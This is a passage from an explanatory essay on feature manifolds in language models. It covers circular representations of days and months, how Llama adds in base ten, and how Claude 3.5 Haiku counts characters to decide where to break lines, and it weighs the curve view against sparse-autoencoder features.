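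In the untangling picture, curvature is an obstacle because a flat boundary can't follow a curved class. On a feature manifold, however, later layers depend on the position along the curve, and curvature can make that position easier to use.

### The week as a circle

Suppose we number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and a layer represents day d by the point

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

The seven points lie on a circle, with neighboring points 51.4 degrees apart. The two coordinates can run along any two perpendicular directions in a layer with thousands of neurons, and these directions don't have to line up with individual neurons. The layer's other directions are left free for other information.

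To find the day three days later, we rotate the point (x, y) by φ = 3 × 360°/7, or 154.3 degrees:

x′ = x cos φ − y sin φ

y′ = x sin φ + y cos φ

Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43), and the rotation for adding 3 days moves it to (1, 0), which is Monday. If the days were numbered 0 to 6 on a straight line, adding 3 to Friday would give 7, which isn't a day, so the network would need an extra step to wrap 7 back to 0.

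A fixed weight matrix can rotate by only one angle. To answer questions about any number of days, a network would have to multiply the day's coordinates by a sine and cosine that depend on the number in the question.

### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles like this with sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation using a few directions. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many directions, one for each short stretch, because it then needs fewer of them for each activation. Neighbouring directions are similar, so Engels and colleagues grouped similar ones, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle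 in the right order. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

Any two unrelated features can be plotted against each other, so Engels and colleagues defined what makes a feature truly two-dimensional. A feature qualifies only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups of features in GPT-2 on a score based on this definition.

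Each circle is curved but lies in a plane, so Engels and colleagues still call the circles linear in one sense. This fits Olah's 2025 remark that linear representations need not conflict with the manifold hypothesis.

A model can have a circular representation without using it for arithmetic. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", GPT-2 correctly answered 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months, about what guessing would give. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143.

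Engels and colleagues tested whether the two better models use their circles by moving the starting day to another day's position on the circle. They set the rest of the activations at the starting day's word to their average over all prompts. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the layer's entire activations at that word. The models therefore use the starting day's position on the circle. But the experiment changed only the input to the arithmetic, so it doesn't show that the models compute the answer by rotation.

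### Adding in base ten

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B instead answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 and then converting 14 into February.

They located the part of the layer 18 activations that carried the result and copied it from questions about months into ordinary sums. In over 60% of cases the model then gave the total from the month question, such as 14, or sometimes that total plus 100. It never gave a month. The copied activations also distinguished totals of 3 and 15, which a rotation around a circle of twelve months would have put at the same point, March.

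Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition in that layer to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Zeroing these neurons cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons respond periodically, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 14 shares a position with 4. Several neurons together produce an output that points to that position.

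So the model does use circles to add, but they represent decimal numbers rather than months. At the end of the prompt, researchers can't reliably find a circle for the answer's month until layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum. The visible circle of months made it natural to guess that the model adds by rotating around it, and researchers could reject that guess only by intervening on the model and examining its neurons. The result covers one model, and Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how that model converts 14 into February.

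### Deciding where to break a line

The most complete account of a network using a curve is Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. Olah is one of the seven authors.

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, without character counts. To predict a line break, it has to estimate the length of the current line, the usual line width and the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the correct breaks with high probability. In their main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum.", needs ten characters including the space, so the model should start a new line.

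The model first counts, and Gurnee and colleagues averaged its activations after the early layers for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. The curve would have been easy to miss, because a probe that predicted the count using a single direction explained 98.5% of the variation.

Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier positions to later ones, build the curve together. In the first layer, the output of each important head lies almost on a straight line. Each head roughly estimates the number of characters since the last line break by counting about four per token, then corrects for long or short tokens. The heads cover different ranges, and the sum of their outputs is curved. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

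The model then compares the count with the line width. At each line break it has a similar curve for the width of the line that just ended. An attention head gives each earlier position a score and attends most to the positions with the highest scores:

score = (W_Q x)·(W_K y)

Here x and y are the activations at the current and earlier positions, and W_Q and W_K are the head's weights. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "boundary heads" for heads whose weights twist one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A boundary head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

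A simplified version with a circle shows why a curve helps. Suppose each character adds 2 degrees and the head rotates the count by 16 degrees, or eight characters. For count i and width k, the score is cos(2° × (i + 8 − k)), which is highest when eight characters are left. If the model stored both numbers along straight lines instead, the score would be proportional to their product.

| Count | Width | Characters left | Score with straight lines | Score with circles |
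|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 2,100 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 100 | 40 | 6,000 | 0.44 |
| 92 | 100 | 8 | 9,200 | 1.00 |

With straight representations, a half-empty wide line of text scores higher than a nearly full narrow one, so no single threshold works for both widths. A circular representation gives the same score whenever eight characters are left, regardless of the line's width.

A plain circle wouldn't separate nearby counts well enough, though, because the score with 7 or 9 characters left would be 0.999, almost the same as with 8. The real curve winds through six dimensions, which separates nearby counts better without making the activations very large. The model also combines several boundary heads with different offsets. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, but together the heads distinguish them.

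Finally, the model computes whether the next word fits on the line. In the later layers, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. If we plot one against the other, a straight line separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied a flat boundary of this kind to real text, it ranked a position where a line break belonged above one where it didn't 91% of the time.

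### Tests of the line-breaking account

Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions of the count curve from an early layer, which greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they also replaced the activations for 42 characters with the averages for other counts. Changing only those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Similar interventions worked on the two dimensions that represent the number of characters left.

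Gurnee and colleagues also used the account to design a misleading input. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in listings of changes to computer code they also attend to the string "@@". Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew their attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original text. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect. The few with much larger effects were mostly code symbols, and strings that drew more attention away from the line break tended to reduce the probability more.

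These tests support the main steps, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or how it handles words made of several tokens. A follow-up on open models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, also finds features that respond most at particular positions in a line. It reports that automatically generated labels often miss these features' role in counting.

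### One curve or many features

Sparse autoencoder features can also describe the count without reference to a manifold. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, much as each curve detector in InceptionV1 responds to a range of orientations. Usually two are active at a time, and together the ten reproduce the count curve closely, with slight kinks.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that such lists miss the proper unit of explanation. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and found that all five broke curves into overlapping fragments. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade, so nobody could tell from one feature that the years form a curve. Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that this may explain why autoencoders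 trained on the same data can learn different features, since a curve can be divided in many ways. But in the line-breaking study, autoencoders of different sizes divided the count curve in nearly the same way.

Steering experiments, which change a model's activations to change its output, also support a curved representation. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B from one day of the week to another. The most likely answer passed through the days in between when they followed a curve fitted through all seven days, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours when they moved in a straight line. This is some evidence that the curve matters to the model's behaviour, though the papers by Bhalla, Wurgaft and Feucht share several authors at the company Goodfire and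 so aren't independent.

Gurnee and colleagues hold that the description by features and the description by a curve are both correct, but that the curve is often simpler. They call the extra effort of following many small features and their interactions a "complexity tax". Their argument is persuasive for the count, where one curve and a twist replace dozens of interactions between count features and width features.

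It is less persuasive for the days of the week. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between two days are meaningful. They repeated the steering along the curve but began at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly in between. The smooth change that Wurgaft and colleagues saw may therefore be a result of intervening close to the output.

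Gupta and colleagues found little evidence that the gaps between days on the circle represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift, but phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They then moved the activations halfway to the next day and asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction off the circle, which separates early from late, changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days moved the activations towards the centre of the circle, not into the gaps.

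Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, though they don't dismiss the arrangement as meaningless. Weekdays are already discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently. Treating the days as a list of seven features may lose little, but treating a count with 150 possible values that way loses their order, which is what makes the boundary heads understandable.

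### Topology and autoencoder features

Researchers have also applied Mapper, a method from topological data analysis, to sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 small. Mapper divides the data into overlapping groups and draws a graph with one node per group, linking two nodes if their groups share members. One part of the graph ran from phrases like "associated with", through verbs like "connect" and "refer", to phrases like "according to". The researchers interpreted this as a progression towards more explicit relationships. They didn't test whether GPT-2 uses this progression in its computation, so it is only a suggested way to organize the features.

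The graph also depends on how similarity is measured. The researchers compared features by the correlation of their activity across a body of text, whereas Engels and colleagues had compared the features' directions to find the circles. Bhalla and colleagues tried five measures on features for colours, days and temperatures. Comparing directions failed to group the features correctly, and so did correlating how strongly the features respond. The two measures that worked best were based on which features are active together. Bhalla and colleagues used one of these to find groups without labels, including an unexpected one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. This is a partial step towards a procedure for finding manifolds that nobody has named in advance, though they call it a workaround until better tools exist.

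### What this changes about the 2014 picture

The line-breaking study is evidence that geometry can help explain a particular network. After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would be others, because one head couldn't produce enough curvature in the output. The geometry gave them something specific to look for next, which the picture of untangling classes had not given Olah. They could use it this way because they knew which quantity the curve represented and which weights acted on the curve, and could change a position on the curve to see what happened.

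Very little of this is topological. The count curve has two ends and doesn't cross itself, so it is topologically equivalent to a straight segment. Yet the comparison would fail on a straight segment, because it depends on the curve's angles and distances. Even the hole in the weekday circle appears only after a researcher joins seven clusters with a curve, and Gupta and colleagues found little evidence that the model uses the points in between.

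Class manifolds also play a small part. The decision to break a line ends with a flat boundary between two classes, much as Olah described in 2014. But Gurnee and colleagues explained the decision as a comparison between the space left on the line and the length of the next word, and they didn't need to know the shape of the set of all texts that call for a line break.

They began with probes and interventions alone, not with geometry, and made little progress because they didn't know which quantities the model represented. They learned from sparse features that the model keeps the character count separate from the line width and stores the width at the line breaks. They call the result an "existence proof more than a general recipe". The task also helped, because anyone can label every point on the curve by counting characters. For the steps that depend on meaning, such as predicting that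 the next word is "aluminum", they relied on features alone.
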